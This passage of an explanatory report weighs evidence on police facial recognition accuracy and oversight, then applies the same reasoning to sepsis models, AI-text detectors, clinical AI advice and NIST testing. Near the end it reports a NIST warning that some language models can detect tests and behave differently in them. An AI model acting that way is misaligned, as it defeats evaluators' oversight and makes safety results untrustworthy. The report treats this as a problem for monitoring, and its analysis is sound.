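| 0.70 | About 62% | About 36,000 |
| 0.80 | About 74% | About 2,000 |

Both rows are consistent with the same 74%. The laboratory used good photographs and a much smaller database, so neither row is a forecast. But the number of searches that return only strangers differs 18-fold between two plausible thresholds, and the threshold police use remains secret.

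A rise in the share of possible matches may not mean that performance has improved. The share was 56% in 2024 before police chiefs temporarily raised the threshold. The increase to 74% could reflect better images, a lower threshold, a larger database or a change in how forces count.

The inspectors also found that some officers relied on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Some forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to false matches.

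The data protection regulator reached a similar view of the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the five forces it audited complied better with data protection law in live use than in retrospective searches. Some of the difference may arise because live deployments take place in public, with signs and published results, while an officer can run a retrospective search at a desk without anyone outside the force noticing.

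When the regulator asked the public about police facial recognition, 53% named accuracy as a top factor in regulating it, more than named any other factor, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Only 35% named officer training. Search totals and compliance rates give little information about accuracy.

### Why wrongful arrests give no error rate

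Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York in five years, The Chief reports. These are only the cases that one organisation knows about. A defendant may never learn that police used facial recognition, and an innocent person may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of custody. If the NYPD had run 26,000 searches a year throughout, seven wrongful arrests would be about one per 19,000 searches, but the true rate could be higher.

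The number of searches is also the wrong denominator, because most searches don't lead to an arrest and so can't lead to a wrongful one. A useful rate would divide wrongful arrests by all arrests that followed a match. No published American dataset appears to contain both numbers.

Critics can make the mistake of inferring a failure rate from a handful of wrongful arrests. These cases prove that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do. They are also not a random sample, because lawyers and reporters are more likely to find someone with a strong alibi or an obvious difference in height from the culprit. Mistakes are probably harder to discover when the suspect closely resembles the culprit and has no alibi.

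Confirmed leads are also a weak measure because they capture only the software's successes, such as a search that helped solve a murder. If the right person is in the database but the software ranks a stranger above them, the log contains either "no match" or a lead that went nowhere, and the investigator has no way of knowing that the software missed the culprit.

An arrest doesn't prove that a match was correct. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law described an extreme example in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). NYPD officers searched with a poor picture of a man stealing beer and got no useful matches. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson, chose a candidate from the results and arrested that candidate. The case would count as a success in a table of arrests, although the software had matched the arrested man with Harrelson's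 picture rather than the suspect's.

Convictions are better evidence than arrests that a facial recognition match was correct, but only if the prosecution had evidence that did not depend on the match. Otherwise the court may repeat the original error.

### Leads and what officers did with them

Police departments answer many of these concerns by saying that a match is only a lead. Under the policy in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a result is a lead, not probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. James O'Neill, then the city's police commissioner, said in 2019 that the force was not locking anyone up on a facial recognition hit (City & State, *O’Neill*).

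This policy has a good argument behind it. Detectives have always followed weak leads, including anonymous tips, and they discard most of them after a few checks. If officers test every match against independent evidence, a wrong one wastes some of their time, and the innocent person may never hear about it. Software that is often wrong could still be worth using this way, particularly in a murder investigation with no other leads.

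The policy fails when the next piece of evidence isn't independent. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) reports that a witness picked Trevis Williams' photograph from an array. A department spokesperson told the paper that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology. The department could say that it had followed this rule, since a witness had also identified Williams.

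Facial recognition software searches a large database for the people who look most like the culprit, so if it returns an innocent look-alike, a witness is likely to choose that person too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a match has a 50% chance of being right and the witness would pick the true culprit 70% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent stranger only 5% of the time, choosing the suspect raises the probability of guilt to 93%. If the stranger is a look-alike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%, even though the identification looks like strong confirmation in both cases.

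Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit had the same flaw, but worse. The security contractor who picked him from the line-up had never seen the thief in person and had only watched the shop's video. She was therefore comparing Williams's photograph with the same footage from which police had taken the search image.

McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, went further and treated candidate results as probable cause. Local station Action News Jax reported an earlier case from the area, in which officers arrested a man from Fort Myers, about 300 miles away, after the software gave a "93% match" with a suspect in Jacksonville Beach. Witnesses had also picked him from a line-up, and prosecutors later dropped the case. An officer could easily misread the score as a 93% chance that the man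 was guilty.

In January 2025, *The Washington Post* looked for a wider pattern and found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The reporters could examine only departments that kept and released detailed records, so they couldn't say what share of all arrests this represented. Still, the problem extends beyond a single detective or department, and the British inspectors found the same over-reliance under different laws and with different software.

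Some opponents would reject the technology even if police followed every rule. Guariglia (2025) calls it too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate, in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Better records could show whether officers treat a match as "only a lead", but they could not settle this objection, which concerns surveillance rather than error.

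### What a search log needs

An auditor has to be able to follow a search from the original picture to the end of the case. The log should therefore record every search, including those that return nothing and those that another unit or agency runs for the force.

| Field | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| A reference number shared with the case file | Whether searches are missing from the log, and which arrests followed a match |
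| Who asked for the search, who ran it and why | Whether officers tried a second unit after the first found nothing |
| The original image and any edited version | Whether the picture was good enough, and whether anyone altered or replaced it |
| The database, its size, the software version and the threshold | Whether results from different years are comparable |
| Every candidate returned, with rank and score | How far down the list the chosen person was |
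| Each reviewer's name, decision, reason and time | Whether the required checks took place before detectives received the lead |
| Other evidence, with the date officers obtained it and whether it relied on the match | Whether police had independent evidence before a line-up or arrest |
| When police told the defence about the search | Whether the suspect had a chance to challenge the match |
| The final outcome, including dropped charges and the reason | How many leads turned out to be wrong |

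The entry for other evidence matters most for testing the police case, and it is probably the one officers are most likely to leave vague. Writing "witness identification" isn't enough if the witness chose from a photo array that police built around the match.

Even in a complete log, many matches are unresolved because detectives drop leads without finding out whether they were right. An auditor can investigate a random sample of leads further. If 300 sampled leads all proved correct, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the force's leads were wrong. With 30, the limit would be about 10%. Leads that remain unresolved should stay in the results as a separate category, since leaving them out would probably make the software look more accurate than it is.

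To find missed matches, a force needs some searches with known answers. It could put custody-style photographs of consenting volunteers in a test copy of the database, slip other pictures of them into the ordinary queue, and count how often analysts found the match. The queued pictures should be as blurred and badly lit as the force's usual CCTV stills. In Cardiff, most of the images officers submitted were too poor to analyse, so a test that used only clear ones would leave out the most common reason for failure.

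## Deciding whether to deploy and monitoring afterwards

By early 2026 Essex Police had two independent studies of its live system but no agreed standard for how many missed matches were too many. The force's guide to the studies gives only one numerical limit on errors, the national limit of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. A force that writes down its requirements before a trial can't adjust them to fit the result. It also has to decide whose evidence to trust, whether the system does any good, and what would make it stop using the system.

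### Who controls the evidence

An evaluator's independence depends on access as well as funding. The police or the Home Office funded all the main evaluations except the University of Essex study of the London trials. But even the Essex researchers needed the Metropolitan Police's permission to sit in its control rooms, and the university calls the access they received "unprecedented". A force that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. The Cardiff researchers were in a firmer position because the Home Office had made an independent evaluation a condition of the force's grant.

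Evaluators also depend less on the police if they collect their own data. Fussey kept his own record of each alert in London, while Davies and colleagues relied on operators' logbooks in Cardiff, which had gaps. The laboratory and the Cambridge team knew who their volunteers were, so they didn't need officers to tell them which alerts were correct.

Fussey and Murray offered the Metropolitan Police a right of reply, and their outside readers included someone from NIST, two government-appointed commissioners and the director of Big Brother Watch. Showing a draft to the police and their critics helps catch mistakes, provided the researchers have the final say on the text.

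The Cambridge findings were published more than a year after the trial. The actors walked past the cameras in February 2025, and Essex Police was discussing the results with its ethics advisers by November. The report on Essex Police's website is version 6, dated 12 March 2026. Several drafts are normal, and one of the researchers spoke to reporters about the racial difference once the report was out. But the contract for a trial should set the publication date, so that a force can't hold back an unwelcome result while it decides what to do.

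The National Physical Laboratory wrote its report on Corsight's software for two policing bodies, one of them the office of the policing chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor. Taylor then helped Essex Police interpret the results, which he was well qualified to do, though he was not an outsider.

Jennings wrote and owns the force's equality assessment and is also an authorising officer, who approves deployments. A force should give those jobs to different people, since an officer who has approved dozens of deployments has a reason to find them fair. Jennings says Fussey will review the force's governance and human rights compliance, on a date still to be agreed.

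### Whether the system is useful

Even accurate software may make little difference to policing. Without it, officers might have found the same people at home a week later, or made as many arrests on their ordinary duties. Fussey and Murray found that the London trials had no clear plan for testing the technology's value to policing. The legal scholar Karen Yeung said police trials had not provided clear evidence of operational benefits, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*.

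Police usually cite arrests to show what facial recognition achieves. Liberty Investigates reports that the Home Office credits London's cameras with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025. Not every correct alert leads to an arrest. The Metropolitan Police had 2,067 correct alerts and made 962 arrests in 2024–25, according to POST.

The Metropolitan Police also cites a fall in crime during its six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were down 21%, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. This comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall. The force chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, Biometric Update reports, and crime often falls anyway in an area picked when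 its crime rate is unusually high. The force had also used facial recognition there before, probably including during the earlier period. A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres without the cameras over the same months.

The Cambridge researchers studied crime directly and, according to Big Brother Watch's summary, found no noticeable impact during or after a deployment. The group calls live facial recognition "ineffective" partly on this basis, which goes too far. A van covers a few streets for a few hours, and small changes in crime are hard to detect. If offences occur independently, an evaluator needs about 1,500 offences in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall. An arrest could also prevent offences in another town or months later. The result is a reason to doubt that the vans deter much crime nearby, but it is weak evidence about the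 value of the arrests.

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police and nationally, made a more relevant claim after eight deployments in Croydon led to 64 arrests. She said the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. She may well be right, and a force could test this by listing suitable places and days, then choosing at random which get a facial recognition van and which get the same number of officers looking for wanted people by ordinary methods. Evaluators would compare arrests per officer-hour, including the hours spent preparing watchlists.

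That trial would show whether the cameras save officers' time. To find out whether the arrests are additional, meaning that police would not otherwise have made them, evaluators would have to randomise the watchlist. Suppose police want 1,000 people for less serious offences. They put a random 500 on the live watchlist for three months and look for all 1,000 in the usual ways. With invented figures, the results might be:

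| | On the live watchlist | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| People wanted | 500 | 500 |
| Arrested after an alert | 40 | 0 |
| Arrested in other ways | 90 | 110 |
| Total arrested | 130 | 110 |

The force would report 40 arrests from facial recognition, but police would have caught 20 of those people within three months without it, so only 20 arrests would be additional. A real trial would need several thousand people to rule out chance, and it should record how long each person stayed free, because earlier arrests also have value. The force would keep everyone wanted for serious offences on the live watchlist, since leaving them off for an experiment would be hard to defend.

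### How Essex Police stopped and restarted

Essex Police first used live facial recognition in October 2023 and began regular deployments in August 2024. By early February 2025 it had completed 38 deployments and scanned 383,356 faces with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. In August 2025 it recorded three more in nine days. Jennings describes them:

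| Date | Watchlist image | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | A 1.9-kilobyte file that the system should have rejected | Not given |
| 23 August | A 9-kilobyte file; the two people looked very similar | 55.19 |
| 26 August | A 216-kilobyte side view of a missing child at high risk | 75.46 |

The force says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts. That explanation doesn't fit the last alert well, because the image file was more than twice the recommended size. The match score was also so far above 55 that no threshold the force has discussed would have prevented the alert. The side view may have been the problem, but the force's new minimum face size would not necessarily screen out side-view pictures.

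The alert of 18 August should have been enough to stop deployments. After its first false alert, the force had reconfigured the system to reject very poor images, but one still got through and triggered this alert. If the force had agreed in advance to pause whenever a known fault returned, it would have avoided the next two false alerts.

The force paused deployments on 26 August, and there are three published explanations. Jennings writes that it paused to analyse the false alerts. The force's spokesperson told reporters that it paused because of potential bias in the Cambridge results. Biometric Update, reporting a Corsight announcement, attributes the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator, the ICO, but the ICO says the force paused before the audit. The first two explanations are compatible if the force paused because of the false alerts and extended the pause because of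 the potential bias.

During the pause, Corsight changed its algorithm and the force changed its camera and image settings. The laboratory's report arrived three months after the Cambridge one. According to ecda's minutes, the force told its ethics advisers in November 2025 that it could not determine whom the software had missed. A seeded trial could at least have measured how many people the software missed.

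The ICO carried out its audit the same month. Biometric Update reports that it found a "reasonable" level of assurance that live use complied with data protection law and a "high" level for retrospective searches. These ratings cover how the force handles personal data, not the software's accuracy. The ICO also told the force to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before resuming.

The public learned of the pause from the published audit in March 2026, nearly seven months after the pause began, according to Computer Weekly. Essex Police updated its policy on 2 April and resumed deployments that month, still at a threshold of 55. It made 38 arrests in May, according to Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026). By about the end of July it had run 22 deployments and scanned 353,000 faces. It had received 173 alerts, which led to 57 arrests, and it reported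 no false alerts.

The force restarted with only the supplier's assurance about the new algorithm, and its website lists no seeded trial of the updated system.

### What a run without false alerts can show

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

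The limit is about one false alert per 118,000 for the 353,000 faces and 1.7% for the 173 alerts. The second limit assumes that somebody checked every alert, but Biometric Update reports only 143 interventions. Essex Police counts an alert as false if an operator or an officer on the street decides that it was, so the other 30 may count as correct without an identity check. Using only the 143 raises the limit to 2.1% and leaves the other 30 unresolved.

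The force's website also lists one deployment with 15 correct alerts, no incorrect alerts and one "incorrect intervention". Perhaps officers stopped the wrong person after the software had flagged the right one. That would not count as a false alert, but the person stopped would experience it the same way.

Finding no false alerts in 353,000 faces after the pause doesn't show that the update reduced them. Jennings counts four false alerts in 2,586,230 faces before the pause, or one in about 647,000. At that rate, the force had a 58% chance of recording none in the next 353,000. It would have to scan about 1.9 million faces without a false alert to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. The earlier rate also differs between police documents. According to the website, the four false alerts came from "more than 108,000 faces", but Jennings's total is more plausible because a single deployment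 in Southend scanned 39,401.

The number of missed matches remains unknown, so the alerts since April are consistent with either the laboratory's recognition rate of 89% or Chelmsford's 50.7%. Alerts became more frequent after the pause, rising from about one per 7,300 faces to one per 2,000, although the watchlists were only slightly longer. The updated software may be finding more wanted people, but the force may also have picked better sites or counted faces differently.

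The force could have helped settle this by having five volunteers walk past the cameras at each of the 22 deployments, for a total of 110 passes. It could have expected about 98 alerts at the laboratory's rate and about 56 at Chelmsford's, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### Rules for testing, stopping and restarting

A force could turn these lessons into a short set of published rules:

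| When | What the force does |
|---|---|
| Before a trial | Publishes the lowest TPIR, the highest FPIR and the largest group difference it will accept, and the benefit it expects |
| At every deployment | Sends a few volunteers past the cameras and publishes the results with the other counts |
| After a software or settings change | Reruns a fixed set of volunteers' videos and photographs before the next deployment |
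| After a camera change | Runs a new seeded trial on the street |
| If a known fault returns or police arrest the wrong person | Stops the same day |
| If false alerts reach an agreed number | Pauses and investigates |
| Before restarting | Has someone other than the authorising officer confirm that the fix passed a test |

The limits should apply to the confidence interval rather than the point estimate. If a force requires a TPIR of at least 80%, the lower end of the interval should be above 80%. Corsight's software would pass on the laboratory's result, where the interval starts at about 87.5%, and fail on Chelmsford's. The force would then have to explain which test was closer to its own deployments.

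Agreeing in advance how many false alerts will trigger a pause prevents arguments about whether a bad week was bad luck. Suppose a force accepts one false alert per 50,000 faces and scans 16,000 faces at each deployment, roughly the Essex average since April. It should expect about three false alerts over ten deployments. At the accepted rate, seven or more would occur less than 5% of the time, so seven would be a reasonable number at which to pause. This rule would have been too slow in August 2025, so the force also needs to stop for particular faults.

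The force can use the fixed recordings to compare successive software versions, but the supplier shouldn't have access to them, because it could tune the software to do well on them. The recordings also can't reveal a problem with a new lens or a badly placed van, so the force needs to test with volunteers on the street as well. Fifty volunteers each walking past the camera ten times would give a TPIR accurate to within about five percentage points, if their results varied as much as those in the laboratory's Corsight test.

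Essex Police schedules many of its checks by date, including quarterly reviews of outcomes and a review of its equality assessment due by 31 October 2026. Regular reviews are useful, but a software update made soon after one may go unchecked until the next. The force publishes figures for each deployment, which is more than many forces do. It should also publish any change to the system, and announce any pause, and the reason for it, within days.

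### What regulators and the proposed law require

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces work under common law, equality and data protection law, and guidance from the College of Policing. Algorithms that the Home Office funds must also be independently tested for bias, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. In August 2026 the ICO published its findings from audits of five forces and called on them to check that their systems were accurate. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, Local Government Lawyer reports.

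The government announced a new legal framework on 4 November 2026. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. If forces apply this rule strictly, the base rate should rise, and with it the precision of alerts. Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, sex and race, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for every force. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The watchdog would take over and expand existing oversight roles, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

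Compulsory independent testing would be a clear improvement on 2024, when Essex Police had to rely on what its supplier sent. But the announcement covers tests for bias and does not mention missed matches, retesting after updates or evidence of benefit. The Home Office also says the algorithm in the vans it funds "has already been independently tested", which is reassuring only while the vans run the version that was tested.

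William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would judge whether each use of the technology works, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. Ministers could still answer him in the code of practice or in the Police Reform Bill, which they had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Even with a well-funded watchdog, an injunction would be a slow response to a fault like the one on 18 August 2025, so forces would still need their own stopping rules.

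## Applying the same procedure to other deployed AI systems

Hospitals, journals and AI companies also have to judge how much to trust test results. Some of the studies they rely on are larger or better controlled than the police trials but have the same problems.

### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, which raised the concern that they could help a novice carry out dangerous work, such as making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

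The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked individually on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people assessing their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%.

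Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much AI models help novices, because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with those available in late 2026.

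The trial had a comparison group, which police arrest counts lack. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, but so did 55% of the comparison group. Without the comparison, the 69% might have looked like proof that the models worked.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it at an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

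Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures appear in Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pools outside tests of Epic's tools.

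Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

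Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At each one they used the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Precision |
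|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the study supported the supplier's claim. But at least 74% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis by the study's definition, which a hospital could not have learned from the AUC. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital using another's could miss many more cases than expected, even with the same product.

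The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that period if no blood count is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If a hospital counts them as missed, as evaluators did with volunteers whose faces the software never detected, the model caught only 42% to 54% of cases.

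### Detecting AI-written text

Journals and conferences have begun to screen submissions for text written by AI. In 2026, one leading AI conference rejected 178 papers from one track without review after screening with a commercial detector called Pangram. Those papers made up 18.4% of the track's submissions (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*).

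In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources AI search engines cite, the AI-text detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. By the rule of three, a detector with that record could still wrongly flag up to 1.5% of human texts. If 1% of submissions were AI-written, as few as 40% of the texts it flagged might be AI-written.

In a larger test, Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. It labelled one as AI-generated, a false positive rate of 0.02%. They also built two screens of their own using AI rewrites from 23 versions of language models. One ran a separate detector for each version and flagged a text if any detector did. The other was a single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions.

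The table applies the precision formula to each screen. Pangram's 81% detection rate comes from a different test, which used AI versions of abstracts from 2013–15 (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*).

| Screen | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Precision if 20% are AI-written | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors | About 99% | 11.9% | 68% | 8% | 0.8% |
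| One combined detector | 97% | 0.8% | 97% | 55% | 11% |
| Pangram | 81% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 98% | 80% |

The screen that catches the most AI writing produces the least reliable flags when such writing is rare. Pangram's precision is much better, but its false positive rate is estimated from a single error. Its precision in the last column would be 42% instead of 80% if the true false positive rate were 0.11%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

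As with police alerts, a detector can have high precision and still miss many cases. Pangram missed most of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a recent model from Meta. A detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on Meta's earlier models caught just 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The same method had caught 99.2% of rewrites by Meta's previous model. This failure was unusual, since detectors trained on a company's past models caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested. But a journal would have had no warning of it, because the journal's own software had not changed.

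Writers can also evade detection. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewords text to get past detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then missed at least 96% of them.

A journal can't tell from its own submissions how many AI-written papers it misses, because it doesn't know who used AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same problem with university applications. An editor could run a similar seeded trial by slipping known AI-written papers into the queue and adding new ones whenever a major model comes out.

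### Doctors reviewing AI advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant, with citations to medical sources. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

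The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts imply that the software alone was right 87.5% of the time. Experiments on face matching also found that people did better with software than without it, but not as well as the software alone.

In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the citations supported CORA kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. Citations may therefore affect doctors as high similarity scores seemed to affect police operators. But the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. Showing the same wrong answer to some doctors with citations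 and to others without them would separate the two explanations.

Pathologists gained less from AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 divided by all 560 assessments. The same calculation gives 2% for Chanda's doctors, who changed from right to wrong after wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions. But only 48 of those decisions involved a doctor who was right and then received wrong advice, and 17 of 48 is 35%. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will catch the software's mistakes needs the rate calculated the second way.

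### Where the comparison breaks down

An identity check can settle whether a face match is right, but many other AI systems have no equivalent check. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have been counted as correct partly because of them. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

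Even knowing exactly how someone wrote a paper may not be enough to decide whether an AI-text detector was right to flag it. Karr and colleagues asked a language model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, and the detector Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones. Those flags are correct if a journal bans AI rewriting and false if it allows authors to polish their English with AI.

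Chatbots are even harder to score, as NIST found in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for tasks such as planning a meal or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. Reviewers then judged whether the applications had broken their rules. In an initial set of 741 judgements, reviewers answered "unable to determine" 111 times, or 15% (NIST, 2025). The rules were simple, and reviewers would probably find it harder to agree on whether legal or medical advice was good.

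Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a task with a result they can check. Hong and colleagues could count living cells and sequence DNA, so they did not have to grade the models' answers.

General-purpose models can also change before a trial ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight-week biology trial, and the researchers gave participants access to them partway through. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Evaluators can still compare versions by replaying old inputs, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its street video, but they have to run each input several times.

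The most serious difference is that some models can detect when someone is testing them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that such models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Face-matching software can't detect a test and scores a volunteer's face the same way as a suspect's, so evaluators in a police trial only have to keep the officers from knowing who the volunteers are. With a language model, evaluators would also have to hide the test from the model, and a good result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test. Checking a sample of real conversations avoids this problem but intrudes somewhat on users' privacy.

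### The case for benchmarks

Field trials are slow and expensive, but there is good evidence that a well-built benchmark can sometimes predict their results. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model were close to what the four health systems measured. The company also reported an AUC of 0.80 for a model that predicts when patients will deteriorate, and Patel and colleagues found a pooled value of 0.79 across 542,983 cases. Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts in one test, and its false positive rate on 5,000 others was also low.

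In all three cases, the earlier test used the same kind of material as the later one and measured the same thing. Epic tested its models on hospital patients, whereas the biology benchmarks measured how well a model answered written questions, not whether a beginner could then do the experiment. Even a close match between the tests doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Epic reported an AUC of 0.89 for a model meant to identify patients near the end of life, while three outside studies averaged 0.76. Two of those studies covered only cancer patients, but the largest, of 215,731 older adults, still found only 0.82.

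Epic replied to the review that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, and that outside researchers had since validated its current sepsis model (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). That is a fair defence of the new sepsis model, but Epic also concedes by it that hospitals were using the older one, which more than 100 health care organisations still had in August 2025.

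The ARIA pilot made a small direct comparison between fixed prompts and use by people. NIST scored each application's risk from 0 to 10. A meal planner scored 6.3 on fixed prompts but 2.8 when people used it to plan meals. A travel application scored 0.7 on fixed prompts and 2.4 in use. The fixed tests had only eight and five prompts, and the scores from use included people's opinions as well as reviewers' judgements, so the sizes of these gaps mean little. The results suggest, though, that a short scripted test can either overstate or understate an application's risk in use.

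As with facial recognition, a sensible buyer would screen products with benchmarks and save field trials for what benchmarks don't measure. This includes how many alerts staff will receive, whether they will notice the wrong ones, and whether they would have done as well without the software.

### Testing programmes and legal duties

ARIA is NIST's main attempt to test AI in use. It combines fixed prompts, attempts by testers to make an application break its rules, and "field testing", in which people use the application in realistic settings. In the pilot, NIST gave field-test participants a task and a questionnaire, which made it closer to a standardised test with volunteers than to a police field trial. The programme does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

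A newer NIST programme, AI Technology Evaluation, resembles the agency's face recognition benchmarks. Developers can volunteer models for testing on data the models have not seen, which NIST keeps in a closed system (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, 2026). The programme won't measure how people use the models.

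Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to study how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. They divided monitoring into six areas, including whether the system still works as intended, how people interact with it and whether it is secure. They found that methods and terminology were still immature, and practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents.

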